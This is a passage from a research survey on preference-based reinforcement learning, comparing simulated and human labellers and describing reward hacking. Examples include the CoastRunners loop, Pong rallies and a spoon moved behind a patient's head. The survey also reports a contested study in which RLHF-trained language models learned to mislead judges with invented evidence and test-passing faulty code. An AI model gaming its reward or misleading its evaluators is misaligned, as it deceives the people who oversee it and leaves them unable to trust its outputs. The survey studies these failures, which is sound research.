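A labeller with limited rationality, set by β, picks clip A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2.3 − 2.1))), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference between the clips' totals multiplied by β. An infinite β gives Oracle, and β = 0 gives a coin toss. The tested labeller, Stoc, has β = 1 and picks clip A 55% of the time. If the totals differed by 5 instead of 0.2, it would pick the better clip more than 99% of the time.

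The parameter γ sets how short-sighted the labeller is. The labeller multiplies the reward at each step by γ once for every step that follows it, so the end of the clip counts most. With γ = 0.9, the tested value, clip A gets 0.729 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.86 and clip B gets 1.94, so this labeller, called Myopic, always picks clip B. In the walking robots' 50-step clips, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.

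The Mistake labeller works out the right answer and then reverses it with probability ε. At the tested value of 0.1, it picks clip A 90% of the time. Unlike Stoc, it is just as likely to be wrong when one clip is far better as when the two are close.

The Skip labeller discards a pair if even the better clip earns less than a threshold. Lee and colleagues set the threshold at 10% of the current agent's average reward over the length of a clip. If the agent averages 0.6 per step, the threshold for a four-step clip is 10% of 2.4, or 0.24. Clip A earns far more than that, so Skip answers and picks clip A.

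The Equal labeller calls a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold, set in the same way. Here the difference is 0.2, which is below the threshold of 0.24, so the result is a tie. Both thresholds rise as the agent improves, and calculating them requires the agent's true average return.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO is an updated version of the method of Christiano and colleagues. PEBBLE begins by exploring without feedback, and rescores all its stored experience whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better in most environments, but both algorithms often performed poorly with Stoc and Mistake, the labellers that give wrong answers at random. Lee and colleagues also tried Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers, which amounts to assuming a 5% error rate. This helped only marginally with Mistake,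 which is wrong 10% of the time.

Skip and Equal, by contrast, were more useful than Oracle on Quadruped, one of the harder tasks. This is probably because Oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, so the reward model learns to exaggerate a tiny difference.

Later work measured how quickly scores fall as the error rate rises. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, reversed a fixed share of a simulated labeller's answers at random. They trained agents with the method from *RIME* (2024), which is designed to cope with wrong labels. It distrusts labels that contradict the reward model's predictions and reverses some of them. The average returns over five runs were:

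| Labels reversed | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 848 | 652 | 575 |
| 20% | 633 | 555 | 328 |
| 30% | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| 40% | 120 | 309 | 102 |

Ibarz and colleagues observed human error rates of 5% to 10%, which would put people near the top of this table. But Metcalf and colleagues found that their crowd's majority vote disagreed with the simulated labeller on 25% to 42% of the first pairs. If those disagreements were random, we would expect agents trained by people to do very badly.

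### People and programs on the same tasks

Metcalf and colleagues used a simulated two-legged robot that had to stand, walk or run. Fifty people voted on each pair of clips, and the majority vote became the label. The researchers trained one set of agents on these majority labels and another on labels from an Oracle program, with 1,000 labels per task in ten rounds. In the table, 1 is the score of an agent trained on the environment reward.

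| Task | Matching labels in round 1 | People, until the last round | Program, until the last round | People, afterwards | Program, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Agents trained on human labels and agents trained on the program's labels did about equally well until the last round of labels, despite the disagreements in the first. Agents trained on the first round alone scored higher with human labels (0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 on the three tasks) than with the program's (0.54, 0.69 and 0.96). Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties, which people used and the program never did. That explanation fits the success of the Equal labeller on Quadruped. The ties also mean that in some of the disagreements, the person chose a tie rather than the opposite option.

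After the last round, the agents trained by people fell behind. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the goal. But the voters agreed with each other more in the late rounds than in the early ones, and a majority of 50 votes should cancel out most individual mistakes. So this gap may come partly from the voters sharing a view of good standing or walking that differed from the reward. The "walking" robot trained by people was running, with both feet off the ground at once.

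Results are also mixed for preference learning from recordings. Luu and colleagues, whose method expands a few labelled comparisons into thousands, compared human and simulated labels on seven datasets. The human labels for the walking and hopping robots came from an earlier project, and those for the robot-arm tasks came from four people who were not roboticists.

| Dataset | Simulated labels | Human labels |
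|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Open a door | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Open a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Slide a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The two Walker datasets account for the whole difference. On the other five, human labels average 75.6 and simulated labels 75.2. With five runs per score, chance could explain the drop on Walker's medium-replay data, but the 17-point drop on medium-expert is about five times its standard error. The average also leaves out Hopper's medium-replay data, which would have favoured human labels, since the researchers used them there after simulated labels had failed.

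Researchers mostly use simulated labels to compare methods, so it matters whether the methods would rank the same with human labels. An and colleagues found that their method, DPPO, had the best average with both kinds of label. But a competing method, which combined the Preference Transformer reward model with the CQL algorithm, did much worse with simulated labels than with human ones. They concluded that the two kinds of label are not interchangeable.

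*Preference Transformer* (2023), which introduced that reward model, gives a reason to expect such differences. The program's labels often differed from people's labels for the same clips. In a maze task with a four-legged robot, people considered which way the robot was heading, but the program's labels did not reflect this. The program also gives every step of a clip equal weight, so labels from such a program cannot show whether Preference Transformer describes human judgment better by letting some steps matter more than others.

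### Errors that depend on the clips

People's errors may do less damage than random ones because people are more likely to be wrong when two clips are hard to tell apart. Li, Kethireddy and Das call errors of this kind feature-dependent noise. They simulated several forms of it:

- In similarity noise, the program is more likely to reverse an answer when the two clips resemble each other.
- In magnitude noise, the chance of an error depends on how much the clips differ in the forces at the robot's joints, since strong forces can make a movement look unstable.
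- In margin noise, the program reverses the answers to the pairs for which the reward model predicts the most similar totals.
- Hybrid noise combines margin noise with one of the others.

The table shows average returns when 30% of the labels were wrong, again with the method from *RIME*. The hybrid column combines similarity and margin noise.

| Robot | Random | Similarity | Margin | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
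| Walker | 363 | 517 | 498 | 369 |
| HalfCheetah | 473 | 381 | 182 | 295 |
| Quadruped | 313 | 214 | 195 | 156 |

The same number of errors can therefore do very different amounts of damage. Similarity noise was milder than random noise on Walker, perhaps because similar clips usually earn similar rewards, so confusing them barely misleads the reward model. Margin noise was far worse on HalfCheetah. The method from *RIME* looks for labels that contradict the reward model, so it has little evidence of an error when the model scores both clips almost equally. With 10% of labels wrong, feature-dependent noise gave lower returns than random noise in 20 of 24 combinations of robot and noise type, though many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

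Margin noise is unrealistic as a model of a person, because a person cannot see the reward model's predictions, but it does expose a risk in choosing questions by uncertainty. Lee and colleagues found that asking about the pairs the reward model was least sure of gave the best results on Quadruped. If people also find those pairs hard to judge, choosing questions this way would collect more errors from people than from Oracle.

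Li, Kethireddy and Das also replaced the simulated labeller with vision-language models, which judged images instead of looking up the reward. In CartPole, the smallest model's labels disagreed with the reward on 46% of pairs, little better than guessing. An agent trained on those labels still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent trained with the same share of random errors. Most of the model's errors involved images that looked alike. Two larger models made fewer errors, but their agents did worse than agents trained with equally frequent random errors. Those results come from single runs.

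### Scripted users who want different things

All of these simulated labellers start from one reward and differ only in how inaccurately they report it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead simulated 30 users with different goals in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*. For two of their four robots, a program gives each clip three scores from 0 to 1, for stable posture, steady direction and keeping to a target speed. Each user weights these scores differently and calls a clip good if the weighted total is above 0.5.

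Suppose a clip scores 0.9 for posture, 0.3 for direction and 0.2 for speed. A user who weights these 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives the clip 0.71 and calls it good, while a user who weights them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 gives it 0.29 and calls it bad. Neither user has made a mistake, so an algorithm that treats their disagreement as noise will serve at least one of them poorly.

The experiment therefore has 30 held-out rewards instead of one. Kim and colleagues use each user's own weights to score the behaviour that user receives, then report the average over all users, the average for the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which penalises unequal results. Each user labelled only 50 or 100 clips. Sorting the users into three or five groups and training one policy per group worked better than training a single policy for everyone or a separate policy for each user. The advantage largely persisted when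 the researchers added errors of the kinds used in *B-Pref*, which changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

These simulated users are much simpler than real ones. They are all defined by the same three qualities and differ only in how they weight them, while a real user might object to something that none of the scores measures. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

### One reward in three roles

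A current study can depend on the environment reward for its data, its labels and its evaluation, as in an experiment by Kharyal and colleagues. They first trained an agent on that reward and recorded its behaviour. A program then sorted the recordings into rating classes by their returns. If the boundaries were 0, 100, 200 and 300, a recording that earned 150 would get a rating of 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. The researchers fitted a reward model to these ratings, trained a new agent on the model's output and measured its performance with the environment reward.

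In a second set of experiments, a new agent gathered its own experience, and a program periodically labelled that experience using the environment reward. The paper calls the reward "unobserved" here, which is true for the agent but not for the labelling program.

Simulated labels can also hide differences in human effort. Kharyal and colleagues gave rating methods and comparison methods the same number of labels. As they point out, a person has to watch two clips to make a comparison but only one to give a rating, so the comparison methods would have taken more of a human labeller's time, though the difference is negligible for a program.

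They then tested their method with eight people. The simulated ratings had been spread evenly over the classes, but the participants used from 4 to 12 classes, and some put only one clip in a class. The method still beat an earlier rating method, and its agents did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024 which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on anyone but themselves.

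## When predicted reward rises and the held-out reward falls

An agent that learns from a reward model is trained to raise its predicted reward, so that number usually goes up. Sometimes the held-out reward falls at the same time, which means the agent is getting worse at the task. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the reward being optimised without doing what that reward was meant to stand for. A researcher who tracked only the predicted reward would think the run was succeeding.

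### How optimisation finds the mistakes

Suppose a walking robot produces 100 kinds of clip, all equally often. The reward model predicts the exact reward for 99 of them, which have rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. In the last kind, the robot throws itself forward and crashes. The true reward for a crash is −1, but the model has learned to reward speed and predicts 2. The model still ranks about 98% of random pairs correctly, because only 2% of pairs include a crash.

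A simple way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which produces n clips and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. It keeps a crash whenever the n clips include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Clips to choose from (n) | Chance of keeping a crash | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 6% | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 26% | 1.23 | 0.45 |
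| 100 | 63% | 1.63 | −0.27 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 2.00 | −1.00 |

A little optimisation helps because the reward model is right about most clips. The true reward peaks at n = 6. Beyond that, the predicted reward keeps rising because crashes become more common.

A low error on the training data does not guarantee a good policy, because the new policy can make the clips that the model misjudges more common. Let ε be the model's average error on clips like those in the data, and let C be the largest factor by which the new policy makes any kind of clip more common. The average error on the new policy's clips is then at most C × ε. In the example, ε is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. A policy that always crashes makes crashes 100 times as common, so the error can reach 100 × 0.03 = 3, which is the whole gap between 2 and −1. If the new policy produces a kind of clip that never appears in the data, C has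 no limit, so the inequality places no limit on the error.

### Loops of approval

Predicted and held-out reward can also diverge even when the model predicts the labeller's approval well, because of how the agent adds up that approval. People who train agents with approval and disapproval mostly give approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone checked the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or Mountain Car. All but one had given more positive reward than negative, including eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game.

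Feedback that is positive on average is a problem for an agent that maximises its total future approval in a task that ends at a goal. In Mountain Car, the episode and the approval both end when the car reaches the top of the hill. If the car can repeat a loop of movements that earns an average of 0.5 per step, then with a discount factor γ of 0.99 the loop is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. A key press was worth only 1 or −1, so praise for reaching the goal is worth much less than the loop. With γ = 1, the loop has infinite value. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. An always-positive reward is enough to teach an agent CartPole, but in Mountain Car it teaches the agent to avoid the goal.

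To test this, Knox and Stone took reward models fitted to 19 people's feedback in Mountain Car, froze them, and trained new agents on them with 15 values of γ. The held-out reward was −1 per time step, and they stopped any episode at 400 steps. With γ = 1, the agents for all 19 models ended up with the worst possible score, −400. With γ = 0.99, the agents for 18 of the 19 did. Yet for every model, the agent collected more predicted reward per episode with γ = 1 than with γ = 0. They watched agents from five of the models, and all five went round in loops. Many agents performed well early in training, then quickly got much worse.

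The 19 trainers had trained agents that maximized only immediate approval, and they might have trained a far-sighted agent differently. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 online workers each train an agent to cross a small grid, with γ set before training began. Success fell steadily as γ rose. One trainer, whose agent had γ = 0.9, noticed that approval had little effect and that only the punishment key worked. Although these trainers had the chance to adapt to their agents, 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained at least one loop with a net positive reward.

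These loops are a second reason for TAMER to look only one step ahead. The first is the assumption that trainers already take long-run consequences into account. Because of that assumption, Knox and Stone (2012) compare a trainer's signal to the value of an action rather than to an ordinary reward in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*. An agent that adds up such signals counts the same consequences many times.

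An agent that looks only one step ahead learns which actions the trainer likes but not what they are for, so if something blocks its usual path, it cannot work out another way to the goal. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), Knox and Stone instead removed the end of the episode, so that reaching the goal no longer cut off future approval. Far-sighted agents then learned successfully in several user studies. The difficulty returned when an agent updated its estimates mainly for states near its current position, which is closer to how agents must learn in large environments.

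Ibarz and colleagues saw something similar with comparisons in Atari. To encourage exploration, their labellers preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating useless behaviour.

### Endless rallies in Pong

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, some Pong agents learned only to avoid losing points. These agents could end up in an extremely long rally that repeated the same sequence of events forever. Pong gives a point for winning a rally and takes one away for losing it, so an endless rally adds nothing to the score.

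The labels in this test came from the game score, so the labeller made no mistakes, but the clips it judged were unbalanced. An untrained Pong agent loses almost every point, so its clips contain many examples of losing and very few of winning. A reward model fitted to them can learn that missing the ball is bad without learning much about how to beat the opponent.

### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

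Collecting labels throughout training can produce a good agent and still leave a faulty reward model. To check for this, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Although the new agent had a fully trained reward model from the start, it did not do significantly better than the original agent in any game. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the graphs show the predicted reward rising as the score falls sharply.

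Ibarz and colleagues link these failures to timing. The reward model's totals generally matched the game's well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25. This mismatch is harmless if the agent finishes what it started. But if the model gives its reward slightly early, as the player reaches for a treasure, the agent could reach for it again and again without ever picking it up.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) focus on this kind of retraining in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They argue that if a reward model works only for the agent that trained alongside it, the method has learned a policy rather than a reward function, and the reward model was just a temporary aid. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward model, for instance with a better learning algorithm.

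In HalfCheetah, the two-legged running robot, the original agent trained for different lengths of time between rounds of labelling, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million, with the same number of comparisons. Longer training raised the original agent's held-out return but lowered the held-out return of new agents trained on the finished reward model. Each setting had ten learned reward models, with five new agents trained on each, so the result does not depend on a single unlucky run.

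Their explanation is that an agent with more practice soon runs well, so most of its labelled clips show good running. The reward model then learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but learns little about how to get from flailing to running, which a new agent has to do first. The original agent's score doesn't reveal this problem because that agent had already passed the early stage.

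In a second task, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two connected rooms. The original agents rarely left the rewarded room, so the labels contained little information about the other one, and a single reward network sometimes mistakenly gave parts of it very high rewards. Some new agents went there and earned almost no actual reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, all the new agents did at least as well as the originals. The networks were trained on similar data but made different mistakes where they had little of it, so averaging lowered these mistaken rewards. The original agents scored about the same with one network as with five, so an ordinary evaluation would have missed the benefit.

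Both tasks are simple, and the effect of extra practice did not appear in the two-room task. McKinney and colleagues caution that what helped here may not help in larger problems.

### High accuracy and bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on plenty of data, which helps show whether the earlier failures came from having too little. They used 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three robot-arm tasks, and the models' inputs contained everything needed to work out the true reward. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for the agent trained on the learned reward.

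| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Predicted return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 45.0 and 3.4 | −42.7 and −5.6 | 10% and 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 277.2 and 124.0 | −27.4 and 128.9 | 60% and 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 and 10.3 | −47.2 and 248.4 | 1% and 97% |

In all three tasks, the predicted return was higher for the agent that did the task badly than for the agent that did it well. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimised the learned reward successfully, but the learned reward was wrong. If the predicted return had been higher for the agent that did well, the other agent's failure would have been a failure to optimise.

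The feeding task shows how an accurate model can still reward the wrong behaviour. In almost all the recordings, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the distance between spoon and mouth rose and fell with the signed difference between their positions. The model learned to reward a lower signed difference. Unlike the distance, the signed difference can become negative, and it keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth. The trained robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, and sometimes behind it. Testing the model on unseen pairs from the same recordings would not reveal this error, because the recordings hardly ever show the spoon behind the head.

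In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data, but it gave a high reward to a folded arm that was also spinning fast. When Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that did not affect the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, the agent did far better. This is hard to do in practice because a researcher who knew exactly which inputs mattered would already know a lot about the reward.

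Test accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing a reward model. Some models with over 99% test accuracy still led to bad policies, and sometimes a more accurate model led to worse behaviour. In Bakshi and Bose's experiment, the drawer likewise stayed shut under a reward model with 97% accuracy.

### Finding the cause of a low score

Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes of a low held-out return, and different checks can separate them.

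| Cause | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| The reward model does not fit the labels | Compare its loss with the lowest loss the labels allow, and its predicted rewards with the true ones |
| The agent fails to maximise the predicted reward | See whether the model gives a higher return to another agent, such as one trained on the true reward |
| The labeller makes mistakes | Give a simulated labeller the same error rate and see how far the score falls |
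| The labeller wants something else | Compare a model trained on human labels with one trained on simulated labels, after allowing for mistakes |

The check for optimisation failure is the one Tien and colleagues used.

A reward model's fit should be judged against the lowest possible loss, which depends on the share of labels that are ties. The best prediction for a tie is 50%, which has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693. If 60% of the labels are ties, no model can have an average loss below 0.6 × 0.693 ≈ 0.42. The reward models of Ibarz and colleagues came fairly close to the lowest possible loss in BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Their loss was 50% to 100% above it in Hero, Qbert and Seaquest, and more than four times as high in Enduro.

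The Enduro agents played well even though their reward model had a poor loss. The game awards points continuously according to speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a single point, and the simulated labeller always picked the one with more. The reward model could not predict these choices, but it learned to recognise important events such as crashes, and its predicted rewards followed the score closely. Tien and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which reward models with excellent accuracy produced terrible policies. Both results depend on whether the agent can exploit the model's mistakes.

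Ibarz and colleagues also plotted predicted reward against true reward for each game. With simulated labels the two mostly agreed, which they took as evidence against poor fit. But the plots covered only the behaviour of an agent that had already trained successfully with the model, so they could not include behaviour that agent never tried. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model trained on simulated labels appeared accurate in the plot, but a new agent trained on a frozen model in the same game learned the wrong behaviour.

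With human labels, the plots showed clear mismatches between predicted and held-out reward in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the three games where agents trained on those labels had fallen behind. Based on the tests with deliberate errors, labeling mistakes explain only part of this.

### A hidden judge for language models

Language models that learn from human preferences have no game score to hold out. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labeller with a 6-billion-parameter reward model to measure how response quality changes as the predicted reward rises. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised the language model against a proxy. The gold model then scored the language model's responses,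 so it served as both the simulated labeller and the held-out reward.

They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the language model had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when the probabilities of all responses are unchanged, and grows as they shift. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score relative to the start followed

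R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy model and its training data. In both formulas, α gives the early improvement and β the later damage. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and comes back down more slowly, reaching its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. All this time, the proxy's score keeps rising.

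Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and a smaller gap between proxy and gold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. The researchers also tried the common practice of subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In their experiments the penalty worked like stopping early, and the gold score at any given distance was no better than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

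The fall in the gold score also says something about the proxy's errors. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent random noise Z, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and the gold score rises by only

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

of the rise in the proxy. If the two variances are equal, the gold score improves half as much as the proxy suggests. But it always improves. Since the real gold scores eventually fell, ordinary noise cannot be the whole explanation. The proxies must also have had errors of another kind, such as the crash in the robot example, where the model gives its highest score to something bad.

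The same problem occurs in methods without a reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the hidden measure. The share of comparisons that the trained model won followed the same formula as in reinforcement learning. A parabola in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is less certain than the rise and fall. Correcting for response length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

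Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average improvement is then at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

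where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to the prompt. The logarithm appears for the same reason that the best of 100 settings looks only slightly better than the best of 20. M comparisons mention at most 2M responses, so they cannot help anyone find something better than the best of those, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows.

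With p = 1, increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 labels, raises this ceiling by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also suggests that K should grow with the logarithm of M. Stopping optimisation earlier wastes some of the information in the labels, and continuing further risks exploiting the proxy.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold score reached with each amount of data closely followed a straight line in √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this line explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A line in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the square root's advantage was statistically clear only for the larger proxies. The pattern held when a third of the labels were changed at random. However, the experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighted sampled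 responses instead of training a policy, and all the labels came from the gold model.

### Approval against correct answers

Experiments with a gold model can show an agent exploiting a proxy, but they involve no people, so they can't show an agent exploiting people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this with two tasks that have known correct answers. In one, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every hidden test.

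For the reading task, the researchers trained the language model on two different reward models. One had learned from human judgments of answers and arguments for this kind of question, and the other from the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests, so the researchers simulated human approval by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests in the set. Because these tests came from the same set as the held-out measure, some of that measure leaked into training, which should have helped the model write correct programs.

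After training, 35 people judged the answers and 10 students judged the programs. They had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program, and they did not know whether the model had produced it before or after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
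| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% and 58.5% | 40.8% and 48.2% | 31.3% and 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after | 41.0% and 65.1% | 46.7% and 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the first column, the judges ended up less accurate than chance. According to Wen and colleagues, the trained model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that passed the tests people were likely to try.

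These numbers are in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result by making the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

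The judges' answers still show that people can approve more of a model's output while the model gets no better at the task, since they judged real outputs from a model that had been trained, even if badly. But the study can no longer support the claim that ordinary training produces this effect, or produces it at this size. Supporting that claim would require repeating all three experiments with corrected code and new human judges.

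### Labels throughout training, and their limit

The main remedy is to keep collecting labels while the agent trains. When the agent starts to exploit a mistake in the reward model, the exploit appears in the clips, the labeller marks it as worse, and the model's reward for it falls. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. When labelling continued, they sometimes saw the score drop while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but the drops were temporary.

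The correction comes only after the agent has begun to misbehave fairly often. If a labeller compares 100 random pairs of clips, an exploit that appears in 0.1% of clips has an 18% chance of being shown to the labeller. Once it appears in 2% of clips, the chance is 98%. In a video game this delay wastes some training time, but a robot feeding a patient could hurt them before the behaviour is corrected.

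The labeller also has to recognise the exploit. In most of their runs, Ibarz and colleagues used a simulated labeller that read the game score, so an exploit that lowered the score within a clip could not fool it. A person who judges a clip or an argument by its appearance may label the exploit as the better option. More labels of the same kind then strengthen the mistake, but more time per judgment or better tools for checking may help.

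In an experiment, the held-out reward reveals the failure even when every labeller misses it. Outside experiments there is usually no such reward, and a developer sees only the predicted reward, which keeps rising after the true quality has peaked. Aouad and colleagues propose a rule for how the safe amount of optimisation grows with the number of comparisons. The rule does not give the constants for a particular reward model, and estimating them requires either a gold score or new human judgments more reliable than those used in training.

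## When the human and the held-out reward disagree about success

An agent with a low held-out return has failed only if the held-out reward measures what people want from it. Christiano and colleagues used about 1,300 comparisons to train an Enduro agent to keep level with other cars, which would earn a poor game score even though it was what the labellers wanted. After 4 million frames, the agent stayed almost exactly level with other cars for a substantial part of the episode, though changes in the background confused it.

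The researchers chose that agent's unusual goal themselves, so it would be wrong to call the agent a failure. When the labeller and the score disagree by accident, it is harder to tell which is right.

### Labels that defeat their own purpose

In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors working for Ibarz and colleagues marked down clips in which the player died, although the game does not subtract points for dying. The agent became passive. Suppose a jump towards a key worth 100 points succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise kills the player. The jump then earns an average of 0.3 × 100 = 30 points in the game, and standing still earns none. If the contractors consider a death as bad as the key is good, the jump is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100 = −40, so the agent does better by standing still.

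The labellers probably did not want a passive agent either. Ibarz and colleagues had told them to judge each 1.7-second clip only by the outcome it showed. A death is obvious in a clip that short, but progress towards a distant key looks like ordinary walking. The low score therefore reflected a real failure, even though the labellers' dislike of dying was reasonable.

In Breakout and Pong, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from missing the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. A contractor who watched a whole game would probably have objected to that too.

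The "reward pits" in these experiments came from labellers trying to encourage exploration. DeepMind (2020) names a condition that such encouragement has to meet: extra rewards for progress can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". This means that each state s has a fixed number ψ(s), its potential, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

γψ(s′) − ψ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, these rewards add up to zero around any loop. If a step towards a door earns 1, a step away must cost 1. A labeller who favours clips of the agent approaching the door, but does not mind it walking away, in effect gives 1 and 0. An agent that paces back and forth then earns 1 every two steps for as long as it likes.

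Ibarz and colleagues considered the problem a known one, citing MacGlashan and colleagues' argument that people are bad at shaping rewards. They found that demonstrations guided exploration more consistently.

### Scores that favour the wrong behaviour

Sometimes the two disagree because the score is a poor measure of success. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

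That experiment did not use human feedback, but its score could mislead researchers who held it out for evaluation. An agent that learned from human feedback to race as well as the human players would get 1/1.2, or 83%, of the looping agent's score. A researcher who looked only at the scores would conclude that feedback had made the agent worse.

A score can also miss an improvement. *PEBBLE* (2021), which introduced an algorithm tested in *B-Pref*, reports that a simulated walking robot reached the maximum score while using only one leg. The researchers used 200 human comparisons to teach it to walk more naturally on both legs. Because the score was already at its maximum, it could not reflect the better gait.

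### Bringing the score and the labeller into line

Researchers can reduce such disagreements by changing the score or by telling labellers what to value. Christiano and colleagues did both.

The held-out score no longer includes the penalty for large torques. Suppose two robots run equally fast and look alike on video, but one loses 1 point per step to the torque penalty and the other loses 3. No labeller could tell them apart, so the gap in their scores would not measure how well the agents learned from feedback. Removing the penalty makes the test fairer, but it also means a robot can strain its motors without lowering its score.

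They also gave the contractors a written guide, and asked those labelling Atari games to play the game for five minutes first. Some of the instructions were:

| Task | What the contractors should look for |
|---|---|
| Hopper | The robot's centre should move to the right; if the two robots are about equal, prefer the one whose centre is higher |
| Reacher | A dot on the robot's arm should stay close to a target; a medium distance throughout is better than near for a while and far for a while |
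| BeamRider | Shooting enemy ships is good; getting shot is very bad |
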